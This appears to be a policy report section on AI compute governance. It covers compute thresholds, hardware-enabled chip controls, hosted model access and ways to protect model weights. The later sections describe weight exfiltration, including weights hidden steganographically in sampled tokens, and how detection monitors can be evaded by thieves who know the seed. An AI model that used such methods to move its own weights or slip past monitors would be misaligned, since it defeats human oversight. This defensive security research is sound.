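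These checks take time and money, so governments need a way to choose which training runs to examine. Most use total training compute. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model's safety and test it against deliberate misuse. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

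The United States has had no federal threshold since President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, but California has one. The state's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). These developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and they may not make false statements about catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million. A customer that trained one model on 10,000 H100s for 60 days would therefore face extra duties in the EU but not in California.

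Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with more than 20 times as many weights. Better data and improvements made after training can make a model more capable without adding much to its FLOP count. The count is also hard to define when one model learns from another's output. Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds will probably miss the risks that matter, and recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using them alongside other measures of risk.

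JRC's own figures support part of this argument. In one case it studied, developers trained a large model to prefer better answers using about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/80,000 of the compute used for its original training. This raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is small, but JRC acknowledges that similar methods can greatly improve specific abilities, including dangerous ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one counts the compute a model uses after training, which can also make it more capable.

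Supporters reply that a threshold is only a first filter, which selects models to be evaluated for danger. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide which models count as general-purpose. It called training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and abilities but considered it the best approach for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

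This reply works for harmless models above the threshold, which an evaluation can clear, but not for dangerous models below it, which nobody evaluates. The protein model AlphaFold 2 needed less than a hundredth of the compute set as the EU threshold. The 2023 executive order partly addressed this problem by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. More such rules, based on the type of data or on what a model can do, would answer Hooker better than moving the general threshold up or down.

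Governments also have to keep the compute threshold up to date. JRC estimates that the compute behind frontier models grows four- to fivefold each year, so a threshold meant to catch only the leading models would have to double every six months. Its projections of how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the threshold. The Commission can do this without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it hadn't committed to a change as of April 2026.

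A higher threshold would save regulators from examining hundreds of ordinary models. But as training methods improve, a model as capable as one considered risky in 2024 could be trained with far less compute than the threshold. JRC would rather deal with those models through other rules than lower the threshold and give regulators many old systems to examine. Researchers who want international limits disagree even more widely about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that the four that would ban larger training runs outright set the limit anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

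### Privacy, trade secrets and conflicts of interest

Most cloud contracts forbid the provider from looking at a customer's data without permission, except to maintain the system or comply with the law. Compute accounting and workload classification comply with that limit, but technical readings can still reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered a network's structure and weights from chips' physical signals. Their own classifier worked almost as well after they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256. An inspector might therefore record enough detail to recognise training but too little to steal a model, though Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test how much a thief could learn from the slower recordings.

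Foreign customers have another reason to worry, because governments can demand data from companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that a 2017 law in China requires companies to assist its intelligence services, and that the United States used surveillance powers in 2022 to obtain data from at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. European courts have also struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. A health ministry in Africa or Asia might reasonably turn down subsidised American compute if it came with constant monitoring.

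Under one proposal, providers would keep detailed records themselves and contact the government only when they have good reason to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, an American provider could report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with the US government. Occasional checks may be enough for lower-risk work, with constant monitoring only for the largest clusters. These limits would make the scheme easier for customers to accept but leave more to the provider's judgement.

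A compute provider has a conflict of interest when it profits from the work it is supposed to check. Google trains models in its own data centres, Microsoft has invested in its customer OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in its customer Anthropic. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers in such cases. The same concern applies when a government shares chips with a state-owned data centre abroad, where the operator, the customer and the local regulator may all answer to the same ministry.

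### Training across many sites

All these checks depend on large training runs taking place at sites that a provider or inspector monitors. Rahman (2026) finds that a determined developer could spread such a run across many sites, each too small to fall under existing or proposed monitoring rules.

Rahman's main remedy is to track chips as well as data centres. Owners would have to report to a registry whenever they acquired, transferred or scrapped an advanced chip. Training across many sites is less efficient than training in one place, so the developer would need more chips in total and would have to keep more of them off the registry. Rahman would also require owners to register any cluster with more than a certain amount of memory, even if it was below the limit on computing speed. Location checks could then help inspectors find the sites.

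The other measures Rahman favours depend on people rather than hardware. They include rewards and protection for whistleblowers, inspections of suspected sites, and the financial investigations police already use against organised crime. A project with hundreds of sites needs many staff and suppliers, any of whom might report it, and a report becomes more likely the longer training lasts.

Rahman argues that chip registries, inspections and whistleblowers together could make such training detectable again. A registry would be most useful if it covered nearly all advanced chips, but at first it would miss many that smugglers have already moved.

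## Limits built into the chip

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. With hardware-enabled mechanisms, the manufacturer could build conditions into the chip or the equipment around it. If the buyer violated those conditions, the chip would slow down, be unable to connect to other chips, or stop working. A government could then let partly trusted buyers own chips while keeping some of the control that a cloud company has over rented ones.

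Some of the technology is already in everyday use. iPhones use features of their chips to block unauthorised apps, and some online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating (CNAS, 2024). In a later piece, CNAS (2024) explains that such features interest governments because, without export controls, keeping AI out of malicious hands might require surveillance intrusive enough to damage American competitiveness and democratic values.

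### Licences that expire

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple design called offline licensing. The chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence, a small file separate from the export licence the seller needs. The chip doesn't have to be online, because its owner can request licences by email or through a website and load them by hand.

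The file states which chip it is for, the licence's own serial number, and how many clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The chip then follows four steps:

1. When it starts up or runs out of cycles, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks the signature, the chip's identity and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has used before. The owner therefore can't forge a licence, share one among several chips or use one twice.
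3. If the licence is valid, the chip records the serial number and adds the cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it shows an error message and refuses to compute.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last a little over six days. A smuggler could use the chip until that licence and any spares that came with it ran out. If an inspector found chips missing, the regulator would only have to stop issuing licences for them. It could also withhold licences more widely if a new model turned out to be dangerous.

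Short licences let the regulator react quickly, but they use up memory because the chip has to record each one somewhere the owner can't alter. Petrie suggests using tiny one-time fuses, of which a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, six-day licences would need about 285 fuses over five years. A chip with 50 spare fuses would need licences that lasted at least five weeks. In Petrie's basic design, the chip also loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off.

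### Metered allowances

Clock cycles measure how long a chip runs rather than how much computation it does. The clock ticks at much the same rate whether the chip is serving a few users or training a model at full speed, so the sample licence would last about six days either way.

A regulator that wanted to treat the two differently could meter something else. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues list arithmetic operations, energy, data moved to and from memory, and data sent to other chips. The licence would set an allowance in the chosen unit, and the chip would compare its running count with that allowance.

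The chip could slow down instead of stopping when the allowance runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, describes a plan from RAND, an American research institute, to slow the chip to 1% of its normal performance. A day's work would then take more than three months. Intel already does something similar for commercial reasons with Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of its processors.

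Suppose a licence allows an H100 to perform 10^21 operations. Training might use 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Inference often uses much less, so the table assumes 10% for a busy service and 1% for a quiet one.

| Use of the chip | Operations per second | How long the licence lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous training | 4.0 × 10^14 | 29 days |
| Inference for a busy service | 9.9 × 10^13 | 117 days |
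| Inference for a quiet service | 9.9 × 10^12 | 3.2 years |

A hospital running a diagnostic model would rarely need a new licence, while a developer training a model would need one every month. The regulator could increase this difference by licensing each chip for 2.6 × 10^20 operations a month, enough for a month of busy inference but only seven and a half days of continuous training. But this limit would penalise companies that had learned to run inference efficiently, and a developer with four times as many chips could still train all month.

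An allowance for each chip doesn't limit the size of a model, either. A developer with 10,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for closer scrutiny, before any chip needed a second licence. A developer using 48,000 chips to perform 10^26 operations in 60 days would have to renew every licence on about day 29 and again on about day 58. The regulator could refuse, but only if it knew that all those chips were working on the same model.

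### Limits on linking chips

Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer connected chips than training a frontier model, so a limit on how many chips can work together would restrict competition at the frontier without affecting most other uses. In theory, this is the most attractive idea for a government that wants to share AI's benefits.

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed one version in January 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, their paper's subtitle says it aims to find technical ways to exempt chips from export controls. In their "fixed set", the manufacturer groups chips into a pod and authorises each chip to connect only with the others in it. The chips exchange data at full speed inside the pod and only slowly with anything outside. If they detect an extra chip or altered firmware, they shut down. One proposal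 from a BIS request for comments would limit traffic outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second, compared with up to 900 gigabytes per second over an H100's direct links to its neighbours.

Fixed sets would be hard to maintain, because chips in large clusters fail fairly often and the owner would need a secure way to replace them. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may communicate with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity. Two chips confirm each other's identity before they exchange data, and a chip that has reached its cap refuses new connections. Only a regulator or another trusted body can change the cap. It could raise the cap for a buyer with a good record, who would not have to buy new hardware, or lower it for a buyer who broke the rules.

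One way to enforce either version is to encrypt everything a chip sends and give the keys only to permitted chips. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but it would probably need more of them to encrypt its links to other AI chips. Chip designers have a commercial reason to add these circuits, because the encryption would also make a model's weights harder to steal.

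The main weakness is that developers are learning to train models with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. One model of that size, INTELLECT-1, combined results from its sites only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per weight, each update would be 20 gigabytes, which a link of 1 gigabyte per second could send in 20 seconds, so the proposed limit would hardly have slowed the project. A model with a trillion weights would need 33 minutes to send an update, though the chips in a pod could share the work if each had its own outside link. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training and still allow ordinary scientific computing.

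### Rules that can change after the sale

Licences, meters and cluster limits each enforce a particular kind of rule, but regulators may later want a different kind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), that can enforce whatever rules its software contains.

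The second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction and can encrypt or sign what comes out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips. The study's second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), keeps the processor and the enclosure separate so that different parties can design and make them. Two rival countries might trust the result more if each had built one of them.

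The guarantee processor receives a set of rules and checks the chip's work against them. One rule might require developers to build particular safety features into any model trained with more than a certain number of operations. Another might require regular tests during training and block further training if the model became too capable. The rules arrive as signed software updates. The processor can stop the chip if the owner doesn't install a new one within, say, three months, which has the same effect as an expiring licence.

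If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system erases the chip's secrets, including the private key it uses to prove its identity. The system can also destroy the chip by burning out thousands of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep the system independent of the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

A buyer's position depends on who can sign a change to the rules, which could be the chip's owner, one government or a group of governments. If the US government alone could sign, it could tighten the conditions on chips that Indonesia had already paid for. Requiring several governments to agree would protect Indonesia better, but they might fail to agree in an emergency. Without any enforceable rules, FlexHEG could still let owners prove claims about their work. Petrie and colleagues hope that countries can eventually build international agreements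 on it.

Even a perfect FlexHEG couldn't detect intent. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### What exists and what needs new silicon

Ansari rates 20 hardware-level measures on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" measure has a working system or prototype, and a "near-term" one needs engineering but no basic research. A measure that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and nobody has a clear way to build a "speculative" one. Ansari rates every measure that would let a chip enforce rules on its owner as either "requires R&D" or "speculative."

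| Measure | Ansari's rating | What existing hardware offers |
|---|---|---|
| Licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | Signed firmware and secure memory |
| Secure counting of operations | Requires R&D | Counters meant for debugging |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative | Software that shows a cluster's layout |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Sealed computing and programmable network cards |
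| Remote disabling | Requires R&D, and politically speculative | The same features as for licences |
| Several governments approving each training run | Speculative | No prototype |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, and Ansari acknowledges that secret work may be further along. As of April 2026, nobody had publicly reported building a FlexHEG or testing one against physical attacks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) likewise finds that governance built fully into the chip isn't available for most hardware. In at least one related demonstration, in November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to CNAS (2024). That demonstration protected a model but didn't make an AI chip enforce a licence on its owner.

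Petrie was more optimistic about firmware. According to Nvidia's documents, the H100 runs only firmware the company has signed and blocks a return to older versions. Offline licensing needs both features, as well as secure memory, which the H100 seems to have. Petrie estimated in April 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that manufacturers could start using it within a year. Petrie and Ansari disagree less than they seem to, because Ansari is asking what would withstand a determined opponent, and Petrie accepts that the firmware version would be open to physical attack.

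A stronger version would need changes to the chip itself. Ansari describes another of Petrie's designs, which spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls an essential circuit and stops it when the licence runs out. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts, however, that such small blocks would have enough room for protection against physical attack.

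Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such hardware, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If they began in January 2027, the first chips would arrive between mid-2028 and early 2031 and become common between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then the United States and its allies may have less power to require them. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, advances in distributed training and new chip factories in restricted countries weaken that power by about 2032. In the optimistic scenario, it lasts until about 2036.

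A cruder form of FlexHEG might arrive sooner. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with a custom network card that checks a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. They expected demand to come partly from US security rules for foreign data centres under the now-abandoned AI Diffusion Framework. The Chip Security Act is a weaker substitute. According to Newsroom America, its toughest option is a location ping, which wouldn't stop a diverted chip from working.

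Chips already in use can't get new circuits. A firmware update could reach some of them, but only if their owners install it. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update, or that BIS could make it a condition for easier purchases in future. Manufacturers could also tie it to the warranty. Honest companies would probably install the update, but people holding smuggled H100s have no reason to, so most chips that have already been diverted would remain outside the system.

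### The owner holds the device

Chip security normally protects owners from outsiders, but limits built into a chip may have to withstand attacks by the owner, who has the chip in a private building for years. Nvidia designed the H100's existing protections for cloud companies whose customers share machines, and RAND found that these protections don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

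How much this matters depends on who owns the chip. Ansari expects an ordinary company trying to avoid restrictions to look mainly for software flaws, which signed firmware and careful design can largely prevent. A well-funded group in a country with weak enforcement might also attack some chips physically. A government with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be too expensive. The greater danger from a government is that its agents insert a weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip would then have it.

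Software mistakes can spread just as widely. In 2021 Nvidia limited how well some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model. Petrie warns that if a manufacturer signs a faulty version of the licensing firmware, owners who never update could exploit the fault indefinitely.

A cluster limit may also be easier to defeat than a licence. The owner has to defeat a licence on every chip, while a few compromised devices might be enough to connect pods that are supposed to be separate.

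Ansari therefore recommends a more modest standard than tamper-proof hardware. Cheating should cost companies more than complying, and any government that tampers with its chips should leave evidence that inspectors can find. This standard depends on inspectors having access, so built-in limits would add to inspections rather than replace them.

Stronger protection also makes chips harder to run. An enclosure must let out a lot of heat, and it keeps engineers from reaching faulty parts. False alarms would be expensive too. If each chip's enclosure wrongly detected tampering once in a hundred years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a false alarm every three or four days. If the response were to destroy the chip, the owner would lose about 100 chips a year.

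For these reasons, the first versions would suit countries such as Indonesia and Brazil better than China. There, the main concern is that a company will resell chips or rent them to the wrong customer, which fairly ordinary security might prevent. In China, the government itself might help break the protection.

### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia opposes any feature that could turn off its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia's chips don't have kill switches or back doors and shouldn't have them. Reber argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s that gave officials a way into encrypted phone calls and turned out to have security flaws.

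CNAS replies that such mechanisms don't require secret monitoring or insecure back doors. A user could prove claims about a chip's work, or load an operating licence, without giving anyone hidden access. The argument is fairly strong for offline licensing because the chip doesn't accept shutdown commands. Someone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unauthorised licences but couldn't use it to turn off anyone's chips. To turn them off, an attacker would have to stop the owner from getting new licences until the old ones ran out, and a few spare licences on each chip would give the owner time to respond. Petrie would also require several regulators to sign each licence, so that one stolen key wouldn't be enough to issue one.

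The reply is weaker for FlexHEG, because whoever can sign an update can change what every chip will do. A malicious or careless update could stop thousands of data centres at once. Buyers of Nvidia chips already face a version of this risk, since they install firmware that Nvidia has signed. But they chose to trust Nvidia with updates, which is different from trusting a foreign government that could withhold them.

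In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any back doors. The lawmakers' proposals alone had given Beijing a reason to distrust the chip, or at least a convenient argument for buying Chinese chips instead.

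Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole FlexHEG design so that any country could inspect it, and letting foreign experts take sample chips apart to check that they match it. This could address the fear of secret features, but a country that understood exactly what the chip did could still object to giving another government that power. Ansari calls remote disabling politically speculative for this reason, and notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency can't switch off a member's nuclear plants remotely.

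Nvidia accepts some monitoring. Its Fleet Intelligence software can check where chips are without giving anyone the power to disable them. Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that no company could stop smuggling by itself and that Nvidia would share information with the US government.

Another objection is that built-in limits would reduce American companies' sales. Buyers would have to accept extra paperwork, possible interruptions and a foreign government's continuing control, and some might prefer a Chinese chip without those conditions. CSIS asks whether other countries would still trust American technology and whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions.

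The usual reply is that the limits could also make new sales possible. Petrie suggests that manufacturers might get permission to sell to customers who can't buy their chips now. rebuilding.tech proposes leaving existing export controls in place and extending them only to chips without approved security features, which would give manufacturers a reason to add those features. O'Gara and colleagues think the mechanisms could help avert new controls, but that governments would need extremely high confidence before they relaxed existing ones.

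Buyers in the five countries that BIS added to its licence requirement in November have reason to consider such a deal. A Malaysian company that can't get a licence for ordinary H100s might accept chips that need a new digital licence every month, especially while Chinese chips are scarce. It would have less reason to accept them if Huawei could supply enough chips of similar quality.

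## Hosting models without handing over their weights

A developer that won't export chips or publish its model's weights can still share the model through hosted access. Every request runs on the provider's own chips, so the provider can refuse or record requests, set quotas, and close accounts. Unlike the owner of an exported chip, the user has no physical access to the hardware.

### Structured access

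*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives an early and detailed account of letting people use a model without handing over its weights. Weights are information that people can copy, but they are also a tool when run on a suitable computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it.

Publishing only part of a model doesn't prevent misuse while preserving beneficial uses. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the model until they found replacement code online, which gave them its full capabilities. Shevlane argues that this is a general problem with dual-use technology, because anyone who knows enough to use it for good purposes also knows enough to use it for bad ones.

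Structured access relies on the developer controlling who may use the model and for what, through software filters or procedures such as vetting customers. The developer also has to stop users from changing the model to remove those controls, or building a copy without them. When OpenAI first offered GPT-3 through its own servers, it generally allowed some uses, such as picking out keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. OpenAI could change these rules at any time because nobody else had the model.

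Users can still do more than send questions. Customers can ask the developer to train the model further on their own data, and the developer can check the request first. Safety researchers can submit a program that analyses the model's inner workings, and the developer runs it and returns only the results.

The obvious objection to hosting is that it gives a lot of power to companies that sell access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Publishing a model lets everyone use it as they like, but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Publishing may also help powerful people most, since employees, for example, can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor their employers. This is a good argument for public oversight of hosted models, but it is less reassuring for people whose governments have no influence over the provider.

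### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Criminals could have used the same ability to attack software, so Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use.

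Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Some of the benefit therefore reaches many organisations without access to the model, such as a hospital that is safer because it runs the repaired software.

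Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and said those companies might release them without safeguards. The restriction was therefore mainly a way to give defenders a head start.

In October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes. The lowest level covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply for it by showing government identification. Companies that test clients' security by attacking it can apply for the middle level, which allows up to 75 approved users. The highest level is for testing systems such as power grids and payments between banks, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews applications for this level together with the US government.

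Anthropic normally keeps records of what these customers do so it can look for misuse. An approved security company may use the model to work for clients, but can't let the clients query it themselves. This rule serves the same purpose as the ban on passing rented compute to a hidden customer.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a few people in a private online forum had got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. According to Fortune (2026), they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but that didn't mean everyone who could obtain a login had been vetted. The reports describe people using the model, not taking its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off any user it identified.

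### Moving the weights abroad

A developer may want to put a copy of its weights in a partner country's data centre. Local users get faster answers, and their data can stay in the country if the law requires it. The AI Diffusion Framework's control on such transfers is no longer in force.

Hosting a model abroad is risky because someone else owns the building and perhaps the chips. Hackers might steal the weights from any data centre, but in a foreign one, local staff might also take them, or the government could order staff to give it access. Anyone who took the weights could run the model without the developer's filters or records.

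*Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people run finished models. Commercial providers already have the underlying technology for 15 of them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The protections below are therefore better suited to a partner whose government the developer trusts fairly well.

Physical security comes first. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) describes a data centre with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five and watch one another. A developer hosting its model in a partner country would probably want some of its own people among the guards.

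Encryption can protect the weights from people who get past the guards. The developer sends an encrypted file and keeps the key. The local machines then have to earn the key by attestation:

1. The server's processor and AI chips send the developer their signed statements.
2. The developer's computer checks these against a list of approved chips and programs.
3. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only those machines can open.
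4. The machines decrypt the weights inside a sealed area that the operator can't read, and run the model there.
5. When the machines restart, they have to ask for the key again.

The approved software can include the developer's filters, so a host that removes them can't get the key. To withdraw the model, the developer stops sending keys. It may also need to make each key expire, because otherwise a machine that never restarts could keep running the model indefinitely.

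The industry calls this confidential computing. US government guidance on it is still at an early stage. In May, Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) published *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a first draft on the use of confidential computing in the cloud. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes a separate August draft that looks for security gaps in AI data centres.

RAND found that the H100's protections don't withstand physical attack, so confidential computing still needs to be combined with physical security. Weights are also harder to protect this way than a chip's operating licence, because a thief who defeats the protection on one machine gets the whole model.

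### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A thief who has broken into the servers still has to get a very large file out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. If the developer limits how fast data can leave the building, the shortest possible time for the theft is:

time = size of the weights ÷ outbound limit

The limit also has to be high enough to let the model's answers through. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives 10 pages of text a day, at 500 words a page. At about six bytes a word, that is 30 kilobytes. The table shows how many such users each limit could serve if demand were spread evenly over the day.

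| Outbound limit | Time for 1 terabyte to leave | Users it could serve with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 360 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 36 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 3.6 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 360,000 |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 36,000 |

A million users would take 33 days to receive as much data in text as the weights contain. A billion users would receive 30 terabytes of text a day, and a limit on outgoing data high enough to serve them would hardly slow a thief. A data centre that serves one small country is therefore easier to protect this way than a developer's worldwide service, provided it sends mostly text, since images and video need far more capacity.

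Compressing the answers allows a tighter limit on outgoing data. In Redwood Research's design, a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept runs both inside and outside the protected area. It predicts each word of the answer, so the protected machines need to send only enough data to correct its predictions. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) notes that earlier methods of this kind shrank ordinary text to about a tenth of its size. The paper reached about 3% by having the model shorten its answers first. With answers compressed to a tenth of their size, the service for 3.6 million people could run on 1 megabit per second, and stealing the weights would take 93 days instead of 9.

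In another experiment, a small model outside received only ten yes-or-no answers, which it used to correct its own work. On easier tests, this fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. But on several of these tests, the small model did almost as well when it answered its own questions. Sending so little information isn't yet a general substitute for sending the full answer.

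Thieves can also compress the weights. Brown and colleagues found that they could shrink weights at least 16-fold with little loss if they retrained the model afterwards, which would reduce the time needed to steal them from 93 days to about 6. A developer therefore has to base its limit on the compressed size.

However, a thief who used the whole connection would leave users without answers, which would reveal the theft. Redwood Research adds that the limit is relatively simple to enforce, even if the attacker controls every server inside. The author, who isn't a security specialist, estimated a 25% chance that limits could cheaply force thieves to enter the building and a 60% chance that they would at least be useful.

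Anthropic introduced a preliminary version in May 2025, along with Claude Opus 4. It was one of more than 100 security measures, which also include requiring two people to approve access to the weights. The company hopes to eventually lower the limits enough that it would probably detect a theft before the thief finished.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief might avoid attention by hiding the weights in the model's answers to accounts the thief controls. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. A compromised server could instead pick tokens that encode the weights while the text still reads normally.

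Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a way to catch this. The provider records the seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. A separate, trusted server re-runs some requests with the same seed and checks whether it gets the same tokens. Chips round numbers differently, so the tokens sometimes don't match even when the original server is uncompromised. The researchers therefore estimate how likely each mismatch would be on an uncompromised server.

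On a model with 30 billion weights, this limited a thief who wanted to avoid detection to less than 0.5% of the traffic. If the service sent 1 terabyte of answers a day, stealing 1 terabyte would take more than 200 days instead of one.

Monitoring for months without raising false alarms is difficult. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) applied the earlier rule to simulated streams of 250 answers, and the rule raised an alarm on nearly every honest stream. The test is a little unfair to the earlier study, which hadn't specified how to combine results over time.

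Their own test adds up evidence across answers. Its score rises when suspicious mismatches are more frequent than in honest traffic, and falls otherwise. If conditions haven't changed since the test was calibrated, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. On four models, it caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

Thieves who knew the seed did better, because they could hide data where honest servers also tend to produce mismatches. On one model, the test missed them completely within 250 answers, even when they leaked 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service with a million users would take more than a century to leak 1 terabyte, or about seven years if the thief compressed the weights 16-fold.

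But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about a dozen pages of text. This matters for weights stored abroad, because someone who already has a copy of the encrypted weights needs only the key. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues also assume that the thief has no physical access to the hardware, which a host government might have. None of these checks would stop an intruder from using the model inside the data centre, as Redwood Research acknowledges.

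### Learning from the model's answers

A customer can copy much of what a hosted model can do without stealing its weights, by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. This technique, called distillation, is probably the main way that people copy a hosted model's capabilities, because it only requires answers that customers receive through the normal service.

Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper ones. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had used about 800,000 examples, mostly written with its R1 model, to improve several smaller models. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled from someone else's service usually perform much worse than the original. A competitor may still find distillation worthwhile if its model gains a skill in a few weeks that the original developer took much longer to produce.

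In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its figures don't show how much distillation improved their models.

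A limit on outgoing data would hardly have affected this. At 1,500 words each, the 16 million answers would total about 144 gigabytes, a seventh of the size of a 1-terabyte model, and they would look like ordinary traffic.

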